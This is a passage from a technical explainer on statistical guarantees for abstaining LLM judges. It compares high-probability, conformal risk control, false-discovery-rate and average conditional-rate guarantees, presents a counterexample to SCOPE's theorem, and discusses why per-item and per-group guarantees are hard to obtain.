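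| Dataset and target | Method | Acceptance rate | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | Cascade with upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| TL;DR, 90% | GPT-4-turbo, observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Cascade with upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | GPT-4-turbo, observed rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J, 80% | Cascade with upper bound | 42.6% | 90.2% |
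| Auto-J, 80% | GPT-4-turbo, observed rate | 42.9% | 56.5% |

The results for the observed rate are unsurprising, since a threshold that only just meets the target on the calibration pairs will be slightly too loose about half the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin, because the two methods also use different judges. The difference in judges is probably why the cascade could accept about as many pairs as GPT-4-turbo despite having to pass a stricter test.

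A split counts as a success if the observed agreement rate on the accepted test pairs is at least 1 − α. The theorem is about the true rate, which a finite test set only approximates. In the Chatbot Arena sample, about 4,700 of the roughly 5,200 pairs are left for testing, and the cascade accepts roughly 3,000 of them. At that size, the observed rate typically differs from the true rate by about 0.65 percentage points. If the target is 85%, a threshold with a true rate of 85.3% would fail the test about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 84.7% would pass about as often. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the same effect for prediction sets, where a finite test set makes the observed rates spread more widely than the true ones.

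All 1,000 splits also reuse the same labelled pairs, so they aren't independent repetitions. They can only show how the procedure performs on data like those pairs.

Other figures in the paper cast doubt on whether its success rate of 90% to 91% exactly confirms the theorem. In a further test on Chatbot Arena with an 80% target, one version of the cascade accepted 77.6% of pairs, averaged 80.2% agreement, and met the target in 90.5% of splits. A single judge that accepts this share of 500 calibration pairs has to agree with the labels on almost 83% of the accepted pairs to pass, so its average agreement on test pairs should be above 82%. Dividing δ among three judges should raise the average further.

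An average of 80.2% is possible only if nearly every successful split landed within a few tenths of a point above 80%. But random variation from drawing 500 pairs would by itself move the agreement rate by about two points. Either one of the figures is wrong or the experiment differed from its description. This doesn't affect the proof, but it makes the success rates weaker evidence that the procedure works in practice. Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer judges and mostly found success rates below 90%, though their results also have problems, described above.

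### The rate in a single batch

Suppose the team was lucky and its threshold has a true agreement rate of 91%. It puts the judge to work, and the next batch contains 200 accepted pairs. To check the judge, the team has people label all of them. On average there will be 18 disagreements, but the number varies, and 21 or more would put the batch below 90%. If the pairs are independent, the probability of this is

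**P[ Bin(200, 0.09) ≥ 21 ] ≈ 26%**

So about one batch in four will fall short of the target even though the threshold meets it. Larger batches do so less often:

| Accepted pairs in the batch | Chance that observed agreement is below 90% when the true rate is 91% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 29% |
| 200 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

A threshold that falls short of the target agreement rate can also appear to meet it. If the true agreement rate is 89%, 38% of batches of 200 would still show agreement of 90% or more.

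The guarantee covers the true rate, so it does not limit how often the observed rate in a batch falls short. The observed rate varies by chance from batch to batch, in addition to the variation caused by the random draw of calibration data. For prediction sets, *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the exact distribution of the observed rate in a finite batch, accounting for both sources of chance.

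The team therefore needs a rule for deciding when low agreement in a batch is evidence against the threshold. If the true rate were exactly 90%, a batch of 200 would contain 28 or more disagreements less than 5% of the time, so agreement of 86% or lower would be a good reason to investigate, but 89% would not. If the team checks a batch every week, it should still expect an occasional false alarm.

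A customer might instead want a promise about each batch, for example that at least 95% of batches of 200 will reach 90% agreement. The true agreement rate would then have to be about 93%. The team could calibrate for a 93% target, but the judge would abstain more often, and the promise would still hold only with the confidence set by δ.

### Several certificates at once

Suppose the team recalibrates every month, with 500 fresh pairs and δ = 0.1 each time, and issues a new certificate. After a year it has twelve. If the draws are independent and each has the full 10% chance of a miss, the probability of at least one miss during the year is

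**1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%**

This is the highest possible value for independent calibrations. If each had only a 5% chance of a miss, the probability would be 46%. In the worst case, the team should expect an average of 1.2 bad months a year.

Whether this is a problem depends on how people use the certificates. The original 10% limit still holds for someone who uses only the March certificate and chose it without looking at the results. But if the team writes in its annual report that the judge met the target every month, that claim depends on all twelve certificates, and 90% confidence in it is far too high.

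The team can apply the Bonferroni correction here too, by dividing δ by the number of certificates. Each calibration then has a failure probability of at most 0.1/12, or about 0.83%, and the probability of any miss during the year is at most 10%. This makes each month's test stricter. With 300 accepted pairs, a threshold can pass with at most 17 disagreements instead of 22. With no disagreements, it needs at least 46 accepted pairs instead of 22.

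The correction doesn't require independence, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. It also works when certificates share data, for example when a team uses the same answer pairs to calibrate one judge for helpfulness and another for accuracy. The 72% figure does not apply in that case. Misses may tend to occur together, which would make both a year or product line with no misses and a cluster of several misses more likely.

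### No promise about the acceptance rate

The guarantee limits disagreement among accepted items but doesn't require the judge to accept any minimum number of them. A judge that never gives a verdict satisfies it for any α and δ, because it has no accepted items on which to disagree with people. The procedure relies on this when no threshold passes, and has the judge abstain on every item. The *SCOPE* method of Badshah and colleagues, which offers a different kind of guarantee, does the same.

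This happens in practice when the target is strict. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, which contains factual questions that require several steps of reasoning. With a tolerance of 5%, the judge's acceptance rate rounded to 0%, and its reported error rate was also 0%. On TriviaQA, which has easier questions, the same judge accepted 12% of items at this tolerance. Someone who saw only the error rates could conclude that the judge was more reliable on the harder questions.

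Experiments need a rule for splits in which the judge accepts nothing. Under the theorem, these splits count as successes, so a judge that never gives a verdict could reach a 100% success rate. A researcher may reasonably count them as failures instead, since such a judge is useless. Jung and colleagues appear to have done so. In one comparison on Chatbot Arena, they report an acceptance rate and a success rate of 0.0% for Mistral-7B with a threshold set by the observed rate.

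The acceptance rate determines how much human work the judge saves. Suppose two judges have the same certificate, but one accepts 60% of pairs and the other 5%. For 10,000 pairs, the first leaves 4,000 for people to label and the second leaves 9,500.

The acceptance rate is much easier to measure than the agreement rate because it requires no human labels. In the running example, the judge accepted 300 of the 500 calibration pairs, so the estimated acceptance rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points at 95% confidence. The team can reduce the margin to about 1.4 points by running the judge on 5,000 new, unlabelled pairs from the same population. New pairs are also better because they were not used to choose the threshold.

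The team can also set a minimum acceptance rate before calibration, for example by deciding to use the judge only if it accepts at least half of the pairs. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the extra condition can only lead the team to reject a threshold it would otherwise have used. The probability of using a bad threshold is still at most δ.

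## Guarantees that hold only on average over calibration sets

The team's guarantee limits how often calibration produces a bad threshold. Other methods offer an expected-risk guarantee, which limits the error rate averaged over both calibration sets and future items. This guarantee has no δ, so it doesn't limit how often a single calibration misses the target.

Expected-risk guarantees are popular because they usually let a judge accept more items for the same number of labels. "Error rate" can mean several things when a judge abstains, which makes these guarantees easy to misstate, and the published theorem for one prominent AI-judge method is false.

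### Conformal risk control

The standard method is conformal risk control, from a 2024 paper of that name by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. It starts from a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the output is on one item. For an abstaining judge, the loss can be 1 if the judge gives a verdict that differs from the reference label, and 0 if the verdict matches or the judge abstains. With Lᵢ(λ) as the loss on calibration item i at threshold λ, the method picks the smallest λ for which

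**[ L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1 ] / (n + 1) ≤ α**

The expected loss on a new item is then at most α, averaged over draws of both the calibration set and the item. In the team's case, the sum is the number of accepted disagreements, k. With 500 pairs and α = 0.1, the rule becomes k + 1 ≤ 50.1, so the team can loosen the threshold until it has accepted 49 disagreements. The threshold of 0.80 passes easily with 28 disagreements, although it failed the earlier test.

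The added 1 counts the new item, whose label is unknown, as an accepted disagreement, which is the worst case. With 500 calibration pairs, this uses only 0.2 percentage points of the tolerance, but with eight it would use all of it, so the judge would have to abstain on everything.

The proof imagines that the new pair also has a label, which makes 501 labelled pairs:

1. Let λ* be the loosest threshold at which at most 10% of the 501 pairs, so at most 50, are accepted disagreements.
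2. Set aside any one pair and apply the rule to the other 500. Because the rule counts the missing pair as a disagreement, the threshold it picks also keeps the total for all 501 at 50 or below. It is therefore at least as strict as λ*.
3. A stricter threshold can turn a verdict into an abstention but never the reverse. If the missing pair is an accepted disagreement at the stricter threshold, it is also one at λ*.
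4. At most 50 of the 501 pairs are accepted disagreements at λ*. So if each pair takes a turn as the missing one, at most 50 of the 501 turns end in an accepted disagreement.
5. Because the pairs are exchangeable, the real new pair is equally likely to be any of the 501. Its chance of being an accepted disagreement is at most 50/501, which is just under 10%.

Step 3 requires the loss to be monotone, meaning it never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Otherwise the method can fail badly. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) works through a known example in which the losses at different settings are unrelated. Suppose the target is 10% and there are 100 such settings, each with a true expected loss of 12%. With 500 calibration items, each setting has about a 7% chance of passing by luck, so at least one will almost certainly pass. The rule then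 picks a setting whose expected loss is 12%, which is above the target.

### The spread behind an average

A prediction set is a set of candidate answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability, called its coverage. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), Cheng, Dai and colleagues treat the output of an abstaining judge that chooses between two answers as a prediction set, where a verdict is a set with one answer and an abstention is a set with both. The set therefore misses the human's choice only when the judge gives a verdict that disagrees with it.

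Split conformal prediction, the basic way to build such sets, holds back a calibration set and takes the threshold from its ranked scores. If the scores have no ties, the exact distribution of coverage across calibration draws is known. With 500 calibration examples and a 90% target, it is Beta(451, 50). Its mean is 90.02%, just above the target, and its standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points. About 48% of calibration draws give coverage below 90%, and about one in ten gives less than 88.3%.

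The same spread applies if the team's judge, when forced to answer every pair, would disagree with people on clearly more than 10% of them. Nearly half of all calibrations would then let through too many disagreements. To reduce that share to one in ten, the team would have to stop at about 40 accepted disagreements instead of 49.

A guarantee that holds on average is more useful to a company that calibrates a separate judge for each of 1,000 customers and cares about the total number of errors, because good and bad draws of the calibration set largely cancel out. Each customer still has the same chance of a bad draw.

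### Three error rates

At least three rates can serve as the "error rate" of an abstaining judge:

- **The joint rate** is P(accepted and disagrees), the share of all items on which the judge gives a verdict that differs from the label.
- **The conditional rate** is P(disagrees | accepted), the disagreement rate among accepted items.
- **The batch rate** is the expected share of disagreements among the accepted items in one batch, with the share set to zero if the judge accepts nothing.

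The conditional rate is the joint rate divided by the acceptance rate. If a judge accepts 40% of items, a joint rate of 10% means that 25% of its verdicts disagree with the labels. If it accepts 10% of items or fewer, all of its verdicts can disagree with the labels without the joint rate exceeding 10%.

Conformal risk control with the loss above limits the joint rate, which is the guarantee Cheng and colleagues give. They collected human comparisons of 1,800 response pairs from three kinds of dialogue and calibrated judges with α = 0.1. They compared a single judge with a majority vote of three runs of the same model under different prompts. The last column of the table is the joint rate divided by the acceptance rate.

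| Dialogue and judge | Acceptance rate | Joint rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, single judge | 81.5% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| Emotional support, vote of three | 97.3% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Social chat, single judge | 34.6% | 10.3% | 29.8% |
| Social chat, vote of three | 49.5% | 9.7% | 19.6% |

All four joint rates are close to 10%, while the conditional rates range from 10% to 30%. On social chat, the single judge disagreed with people on 34.6% of pairs when it had to answer every one. When it abstained on two thirds of them, it still disagreed on 29.8% of the rest. Cheng and colleagues clearly define their risk as a fraction of all pairs, but they also call it "directly interpretable as an exact error rate", which a reader could easily take to mean the error rate of the verdicts.

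The joint rate is still the right measure for some purposes. Suppose a team is labelling a training set of 100,000 pairs, and people label the pairs on which the judge abstains. If the people's labels count as correct, the joint rate is the share of wrong labels in the finished set.

The batch rate comes from statistical testing, where it is called the false discovery rate. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) defines it by dividing the number of wrong selections by the total number of selections, or by 1 if nothing was selected, and then taking the average. An empty batch therefore counts as zero. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses the same rule for other measures of error.

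*Conformal Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Gui, Jin and Ren, limits the batch rate for language model outputs by using the whole unlabelled batch to set the threshold. Suppose the judge would accept 120 of 200 new pairs at a threshold of 0.85, and at this threshold it had 22 disagreements among the 500 calibration pairs. With one added to each count for safety, the estimate for the batch is 200 × 23/501 ≈ 9.2 disagreements. This is 7.7% of the 120 accepted pairs, so the threshold passes at α = 0.1. The method takes the loosest threshold that passes, and the expected share of disagreements among accepted pairs is then at most 10%. This expectation is an average over both calibration sets and batches, so the share in a particular batch can exceed 10%.

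### The SCOPE method

Most people who rely on a judge's verdicts want to limit the conditional rate. *SCOPE* (Badshah et al., ICML 2026) aims to limit it on average, without the margin that a high-probability guarantee needs.

SCOPE's confidence score accounts for judges' tendency to favor an answer because of its position. The judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and SCOPE averages the judge's two probabilities for the same answer. If the judge gives an answer a 95% probability of being better when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, the average is 65%, so the pair gets low confidence. SCOPE measures the remaining uncertainty by the entropy of this average, which is highest at 50%.

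To set the threshold, SCOPE uses a linearized loss. Each accepted disagreement adds 1 − α to a running total, each accepted agreement subtracts α, and each abstention adds nothing. If the expected value of this loss is zero or less, the conditional rate is at most α. SCOPE accepts a threshold if the total over the calibration set is −1 or lower. With k disagreements among a accepted calibration pairs, this means

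**k + 1 ≤ α × a**

SCOPE's rule looks like that of conformal risk control, with the number of accepted pairs in place of n + 1. With α = 0.1 and 300 accepted pairs, SCOPE allows up to 29 disagreements, while the high-probability test with δ = 0.1 allows up to 22. SCOPE also checks all thresholds and takes the loosest one that passes, rather than stopping at the first failure.

By the theorem, if calibration and test items are exchangeable, the conditional rate is at most α. The rate is a probability over the calibration set and the new item together, so calibrations that accept more items count for more.

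In their main experiments, Badshah and colleagues tested four judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs without ties from each of three collections of human preferences. They repeated the calibration on 1,000 random halves of each collection. At α = 0.10, the mean error among accepted pairs was between 0.097 and 0.099 for all twelve combinations of judge and collection. The acceptance rate ranged from 24.6% for the smallest judge on MT-Bench, which has difficult conversations, to 98.3% for a larger judge on RewardBench, which has easier comparisons.

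SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many pairs as a simpler rule that uses the observed error rate. This gain must come from SCOPE's confidence score, since the simpler rule used the model's probability from a single order. With the same scores, SCOPE could never accept more pairs than the simpler rule, because it adds one disagreement to the count. A team can therefore use SCOPE's score with any other calibration procedure, including the one that gives a high-probability guarantee.

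A mean of 0.098 also implies that many individual calibrations produced errors above 0.10. Badshah and colleagues report that Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically as a judge, had an average error of 9.8% on MT-Bench, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across splits. If the errors follow a bell curve, nearly half of the splits exceeded 10% and about one in six exceeded 12%. Some of this variation comes from the finite test set, but much of it comes from calibration.

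### The gap in the proof

The proof of SCOPE's theorem depends on one equation. Let L be the linearized loss and λ̂ the threshold that SCOPE computes from the n calibration items:

**E[ L(new item, λ̂) ] = E[ average of L over all n + 1 items, at λ̂ ]**

Badshah and colleagues justify the equation by exchangeability, arguing that any of the n + 1 items could be the new one. But the threshold λ̂ depends on only n of the items, so swapping the new item with a calibration item changes the calibration set and can change the threshold. The equation requires a threshold that is symmetric in all n + 1 items, and λ̂ is symmetric only in the n calibration items.

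SCOPE picks the threshold at which the judge happened to do well on the calibration items, so at that threshold the judge will do worse on new items, on average. The equation is too optimistic because it implies that the judge would do equally well on both.

Conformal risk control avoids this problem by comparing λ̂ with λ*, which does depend on all n + 1 items symmetrically. The comparison works only for a monotone loss. The linearized loss isn't monotone, because a stricter threshold lowers the total when it removes a disagreement and raises it when it removes an agreement.

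A simple counterexample shows that the theorem itself is false. Suppose a judge disagrees with people 30% of the time, whatever its confidence score. With α = 0.1, SCOPE can accept a threshold if the judge agrees with people on all ten of its most confident calibration pairs, since 0 + 1 ≤ 0.1 × 10. This happens with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. SCOPE can also accept a threshold after an early disagreement, for example if it is the only one among the top 20 pairs. Altogether, SCOPE accepts some threshold in about 3.2% of calibrations.

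In the other 96.8% of calibration sets, the judge abstains on everything, so all its verdicts come from the lucky 3.2%. Because its score carries no information, the error rate conditional on acceptance is 30% for new items, three times the limit in the theorem. Badshah and colleagues write that the validity of their method "holds regardless of the model's intrinsic capability", but it fails for a judge with a useless score.

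The step comes from *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method for question answering that uses the same rule and the same equation in its proof. *LEC*, which also appeared at ICML in 2026, extends the method to systems that pass hard questions to a second model. It reports accepting more answers than methods based on confidence bounds, including that of Jung and colleagues, which it calls overly conservative. Part of that difference comes from the margin that a high-probability guarantee requires.

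The researchers listed first and last on *LEC* have since published a correction with new co-authors, *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It gives its own counterexample, with 25 independent calibration items and a target of 20%. Enumerating all possible outcomes gives a true conditional rate of 20.8% under *LEC*'s rule. The same example refutes SCOPE's theorem, because SCOPE uses the same calibration rule. SCOPE's conference page carries no correction, and Badshah and colleagues still state there that the method keeps the error rate within the user's chosen budget.

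The failure is worst when the judge rarely accepts anything, because almost all of its verdicts then come from lucky calibrations. A judge that has a good score and accepts half of all items will probably exceed the target by very little, if at all. SCOPE may therefore work well for the judges in its experiments, but a user with a new judge can't rely on the theorem.

### Why no calibration rule can give this guarantee

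Every calibration rule that ever accepts anything shares SCOPE's problem, because its average conditional rate exceeds α for some distribution of items and labels.

Any such rule must accept after at least one possible calibration result, meaning a list of confidence scores with a pattern of agreements and disagreements. Suppose a judge has the same distribution of scores but disagrees with people at random 30% of the time. Because the calibration set is finite, this judge has a nonzero, though possibly tiny, chance of producing that result. Whenever the rule accepts, the judge disagrees with people on 30% of the accepted new items, so the conditional rate is 30%. The same argument gives 99% for a judge that disagrees 99% of the time.

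A stricter rule makes acceptance rarer but doesn't help, because the conditional rate excludes calibrations in which the judge abstains on everything.

A high-probability guarantee avoids the problem because it limits how often calibration goes wrong. The random judge can pass in at most a fraction δ of calibrations, though its verdicts are still wrong 30% of the time when it does. In practice it passes much less often. If the team starts the sequence at a threshold that accepts 22 calibration pairs, the judge must agree on all 22 to pass, which happens about once in 2,600 calibrations.

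The batch rate avoids the problem by counting an empty batch as having zero error. If the random judge's accepted batches are 30% wrong on average, a valid procedure with α = 0.1 can let it accept something at most a third of the time.

Benjamini and Hochberg dealt with the same difficulty in 1995, when they introduced the false discovery rate for scientists who test many hypotheses at once and want few false discoveries. If there is nothing to discover, every discovery is false, so the share of false discoveries is 100% whenever a scientist announces any. The only way to limit that share is to never announce a discovery. Benjamini and Hochberg therefore counted the share as zero when there are no discoveries, and their procedure limits the average share, including these zeros.

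The experiments in *SCOPE* also appear to follow this convention of counting a split without verdicts as zero error. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 15% of the calibration labels to test the effect of noise, one judge had an acceptance rate and a reported error rate of 0.0% on all three collections. Under the same convention, the random judge in the counterexample would have a mean error of about 1%, because it accepts something in only 3.2% of calibrations. Experiments that average in this way cannot reveal the failure of the theorem.

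### Repairs

Several papers from 2026 try to control the linearized loss in other ways. They usually leave a small excess β, so that the expected linearized loss is at most β instead of zero. To turn this into a statement about accepted items, a reader has to divide β by the acceptance probability, as Wang, Ye and colleagues point out:

**P(disagrees | accepted) ≤ α + β / P(accepted)**

An excess of 0.02 adds about 3 percentage points to the conditional rate if the judge accepts 60% of items, and 20 points if it accepts 10%.

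*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces the requirement that the loss be monotone with a requirement that the calibration rule be stable. The proof compares the threshold chosen from the n calibration items with the threshold a reference rule would choose from all n + 1 items, including the test item. If leaving out one item raises the expected loss by at most β, the calibration rule's expected loss exceeds the target by at most β. For monotone losses, β is zero and the result is ordinary conformal risk control.

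For an abstaining classifier with α below one half, Angelopoulos derives β = 2(1 − α)E[K]/(n + 1), where K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of items when one item is left out. If K averages five with 500 calibration items and α = 0.1, β is about 1.8 percentage points. Angelopoulos suggests estimating E[K] by resampling the data, but Wang, Ye and colleagues note that this estimate has no general finite-sample guarantee.

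The stability theorem is sound, but a corollary incorrectly states that accuracy on accepted items is at least 1 − α − β. It should divide β by the acceptance probability. The corollary fails, for example, for the judge that is wrong 30% of the time at random. With 500 calibration items, that judge's threshold moves only a few places when one item is left out, so the corollary would imply an agreement rate above 80%, but the true rate is 70%. Dividing β by the acceptance probability makes the bound correct, but this judge accepts so few items that the bound is too weak to be useful.

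Aldirawi and colleagues show that if a rule chooses among m thresholds fixed in advance, using n calibration items, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most an amount of order √(log m / n). For 100 thresholds, their formula gives an excess of 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration items and 1.8 points with 10,000. With the team's 500 pairs, it gives 8 points, and dividing by an acceptance rate of 60% raises this to 13. They also prove that, in the worst case, this selection rule cannot avoid an excess of this order.

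A team could aim for a lower target to absorb the excess. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that this works if the list includes a setting whose true expected loss is below the original target by the full excess. Abstaining on everything doesn't qualify, because its linearized loss is exactly zero. The team must therefore already know that some threshold is clearly safe, which is consistent with the impossibility argument.

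The repair by Wang, Ye and colleagues starts from an anchor, a threshold already known to be safe with some margin, and loosens it so that it moves past at most h of the ranked calibration scores. A new item falls among those h places with probability at most h/(n + 1), and at worst every such item is a disagreement. If the anchor's margin is large enough to cover that worst case, the average conditional rate stays at or below α.

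Guarding against the worst case sharply limits how many more items can be accepted. Suppose an anchor accepts half of all items and disagrees with people on 4% of them, below a target of 10%. With 500 calibration pairs, the better formula allows h = 15, so the team can add only about 15 calibration pairs to the 250 or so that the anchor already accepts. Gains were larger in an experiment on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, with a target of 20%. One model's acceptance rate rose from 67.3% at the anchor to 77.5%, with an observed error rate of 7.8%.

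In practice, a team has to certify the anchor from separate labelled data, which reintroduces a failure probability δ. The average guarantee then holds only with high probability over the certification data. Wang, Ye and colleagues also tested versions of *Learn then Test*, the method behind the team's procedure. These versions offer the stronger high-probability guarantee, yet they accepted more items than the repaired method in 51 of 60 settings. So once an average guarantee is made valid, it mostly loses the higher acceptance rate that is the usual reason for choosing it.

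Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, state that the finite-sample theorem of conformal risk control does not apply to the linearized loss. Their guarantee holds only in the limit, as the calibration set grows. As in the team's procedure, a threshold passes only if all stricter ones do, so with α = 0.1 the list of thresholds has to start at one that accepts at least nine items. With a target of 15%, the average error rates were 14.3% and 13.8% on two sets of questions. These results are encouraging, but the theory doesn't show how far a team with 500 labels may be from the limit.

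### Choosing a guarantee

Some guarantees combine both kinds. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, agreement on accepted items is at least (1 − ε)(1 − α). The factor 1 − ε comes from a binomial test like the team's, applied to items whose shortlist contains the human favorite. The factor 1 − α comes from building the shortlist by split conformal prediction, so it holds only on average over calibration sets. An unlucky calibration set can produce shortlists that miss the human favorite too often, and δ doesn't cover this. The final bound therefore needs a high-probability version of the shortlist guarantee, in addition to the assumption about confidence and shortlist errors described earlier.

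The high-probability guarantee is the best choice for most teams that calibrate one judge and then use it for a long time. It limits both the rate that users of the verdicts care about and the risk that this one calibration was misleading. The other guarantees suit more specific situations.

| Guarantee | What it limits | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| High-probability guarantee (Jung and colleagues) | Conditional rate, in at least 1 − δ of calibrations | One calibration has to serve for many future items |
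| Conformal risk control (Cheng and colleagues) | Joint rate, on average over calibrations | Errors matter as a share of all items, and people handle the abstentions |
| False discovery rate control (*Conformal Alignment*) | Batch rate, on average over calibrations and batches | The whole unlabelled batch is available before the judge gives any verdicts |
| Anchored calibration (Wang, Ye and colleagues) | Conditional rate, on average over calibrations | A threshold is already known to be safe by a clear margin, and only the average over many calibrations matters |
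| Asymptotic calibration (Lin and Dong) | Conditional rate, in the limit of large samples | The calibration set is very large, and an approximate guarantee is enough |
| SCOPE and *LEC* as published | No rate for every distribution | As a practical rule whose results the team checks on separate labelled data |

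## What the agreement rate says about single items, groups and rankings

The team's guarantee applies to the agreement rate over all accepted items. That rate alone isn't enough to answer the narrower questions users often have, such as whether to believe one verdict, whether the judge can handle code, or which of two chatbots is better.

### One verdict

Jung and colleagues introduce their guarantee as holding "for an unseen instance x", with a formula for the probability that the judge's preference on x matches a human's, given that the judge evaluates x. In the formula, x is a random draw from the population, so the probability is an average over every item the judge might accept. It doesn't mean that the verdict on a particular answer pair has at least a 90% chance of matching a human's, though readers will naturally take it that way.

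That average doesn't apply to a particular pair. If the reference label is a majority choice that annotators have already made, the verdict either matches it or doesn't. If the label will come from one randomly chosen person, the verdict's probability of matching is the share of people who would choose the same answer, which can be anything from 0% to 100%.

Suppose that 90% of the accepted items are everyday chat, on which the judge agrees with people 95% of the time. The other 10% are code, on which it agrees only half the time. The true agreement rate is then

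**0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%**

The judge meets its 90% target by agreeing with humans on 90.5% of items overall, but it agrees on only 50% of pairs that contain code, which is no better than chance. These pairs are a tenth of the items and account for more than half of all disagreements. For a pair known to contain code, the 50% rate is more accurate than the overall rate, but the guarantee doesn't include it.

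*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor's predictions could be right 95% of the time on average but never for patients under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

### Confidence scores of single items

The confidence score also separates safer items from riskier ones. In the running example, the team accepted 300 calibration pairs with 22 disagreements, which were spread unevenly:

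| Confidence score | Accepted pairs | Disagreements | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | 100 | 3 | 97% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 100 | 8 | 92% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 100 | 11 | 89% |

Agreement in the lowest band is below the 90% target. The team still accepts that band because the procedure lowers the threshold as far as the overall rate allows, so high agreement in the upper bands offsets lower agreement in the bottom one. The judge is therefore usually less likely to agree with humans on an item just above the threshold than on an average accepted item. The size of this gap depends on how well the score ranks the items.

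A judge's confidence score can differ widely from its chance of agreeing with humans, so a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance. Jung and colleagues measured the average gap between a judge's confidence and its actual agreement rate at that level of confidence. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority on 72.4% of pairs, and the gap was 21.7 percentage points. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 94%. Simulated Annotators reduced the gap to 9.5 points on AlpacaEval and to 3.9 points on TL;DR.

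For the much weaker Mistral-7B, the model's own probability predicted agreement with humans slightly worse than chance on AlpacaEval. When a random agreement was compared with a random disagreement, the agreement had the higher probability only 45.7% of the time.

Even a perfectly calibrated score is an average. People agree with 90% of the verdicts scored 0.9, but half of those verdicts could be about chat, with 100% agreement, and the other half about code, with 80%.

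### Why no procedure can certify every item

A better calibration procedure cannot solve this problem without assumptions about the data. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) prove that a distribution-free guarantee for each individual item is possible only if the method's output is nearly useless. Their theorems concern prediction sets, but the idea of the proof also applies to the team's judge.

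Suppose a procedure guaranteed, for every item and every population, that it would accept the item in at most 10% of calibration draws if people agree with the verdict on that item less than 90% of the time.

1. Take an item that the procedure accepts after most calibration draws, together with a few similar items. Choose the group so small that a sample of 500 pairs will almost never contain any of them.
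2. Imagine a second population that is identical to the first, except that people always reject the judge's verdict on these few items.
3. A sample of 500 pairs almost always looks the same whichever population it comes from. The procedure therefore accepts the item about equally often in both.
4. In the second population, every such acceptance breaks the promise, so it can happen in at most 10% of draws.
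5. The same limit must then hold in the first population, even if people there always agree with the judge. This contradicts the assumption that the procedure accepts the item after most draws.

A procedure that meets the guarantee must therefore abstain on almost any given item in about 90% of calibrations, however good the judge is. Vovk's version for prediction sets has a similar consequence. If the set must contain the human's choice with 90% probability for each exact item, each possible answer must be in the set in at least 90% of calibrations. With two possible answers, the set contains both in at least 80% of calibrations, which amounts to abstaining.

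The argument fails for items that come up often, because the team can collect several labels for the same item. Lei and Wasserman point out that repeated observations make a guarantee possible. This rarely helps with texts, even though they can in principle repeat, unlike measurements on a continuous scale. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that the difficulty remains when the number of possible items is much larger than the square of the number of labels. For 500 labels the square is 250,000, and there are far more possible answer pairs.

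A weaker guarantee would give a range that probably contains the item's chance of agreement. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, derives a minimum average length for such ranges when items don't repeat. If a judge has a 90% chance of agreeing with people on every item, Barber's formula implies that a distribution-free 90% confidence interval for a single item's chance of agreement must be at least 50 percentage points long on average. A 95% interval must average at least 75 points. These minimums hold however many labels are collected.

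A guarantee for every sizeable group is almost as hard to get. Suppose the team wanted at least 90% agreement in any group that makes up a tenth or more of the accepted items, without naming the groups. It could aim for 99% agreement overall, because even if the 1% of items with disagreements all fell in one such group, they would make up at most 10% of it. With δ = 0.1, this would take at least 230 accepted calibration pairs, even with no disagreements among them. For prediction intervals, Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method does much better than this crude approach.

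These results don't apply if a team assumes that similar items have similar agreement rates. The team could then estimate an item's rate from those of similar items, but the estimate's accuracy would depend on how well the assumption holds.

### Groups named in advance

A team can get a guarantee for each group it names before calibration, such as chat and code, by calibrating a separate threshold on that group's labels alone. Vovk tested the same idea on a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%. With one calibration for all messages, the filter's prediction sets missed the right label for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam. With a separate calibration for each kind, both rates were about 5.1%.

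Separate guarantees for chat and code require more labels. For both to hold at once, the team has to divide δ between them, and 100 accepted code pairs can then contain at most four disagreements. If code makes up 10% of accepted items and the judge accepts 60% of all pairs, a random sample would need about 1,700 labelled pairs to yield 100 accepted code pairs. The team would need fewer labels if it deliberately sampled more code pairs. Vovk advises against letting groups fall much below 100 examples. In the mixture above, probably no threshold for code would pass, so all the code pairs would go to people. That is the right outcome, because the judge does no better than chance on code.

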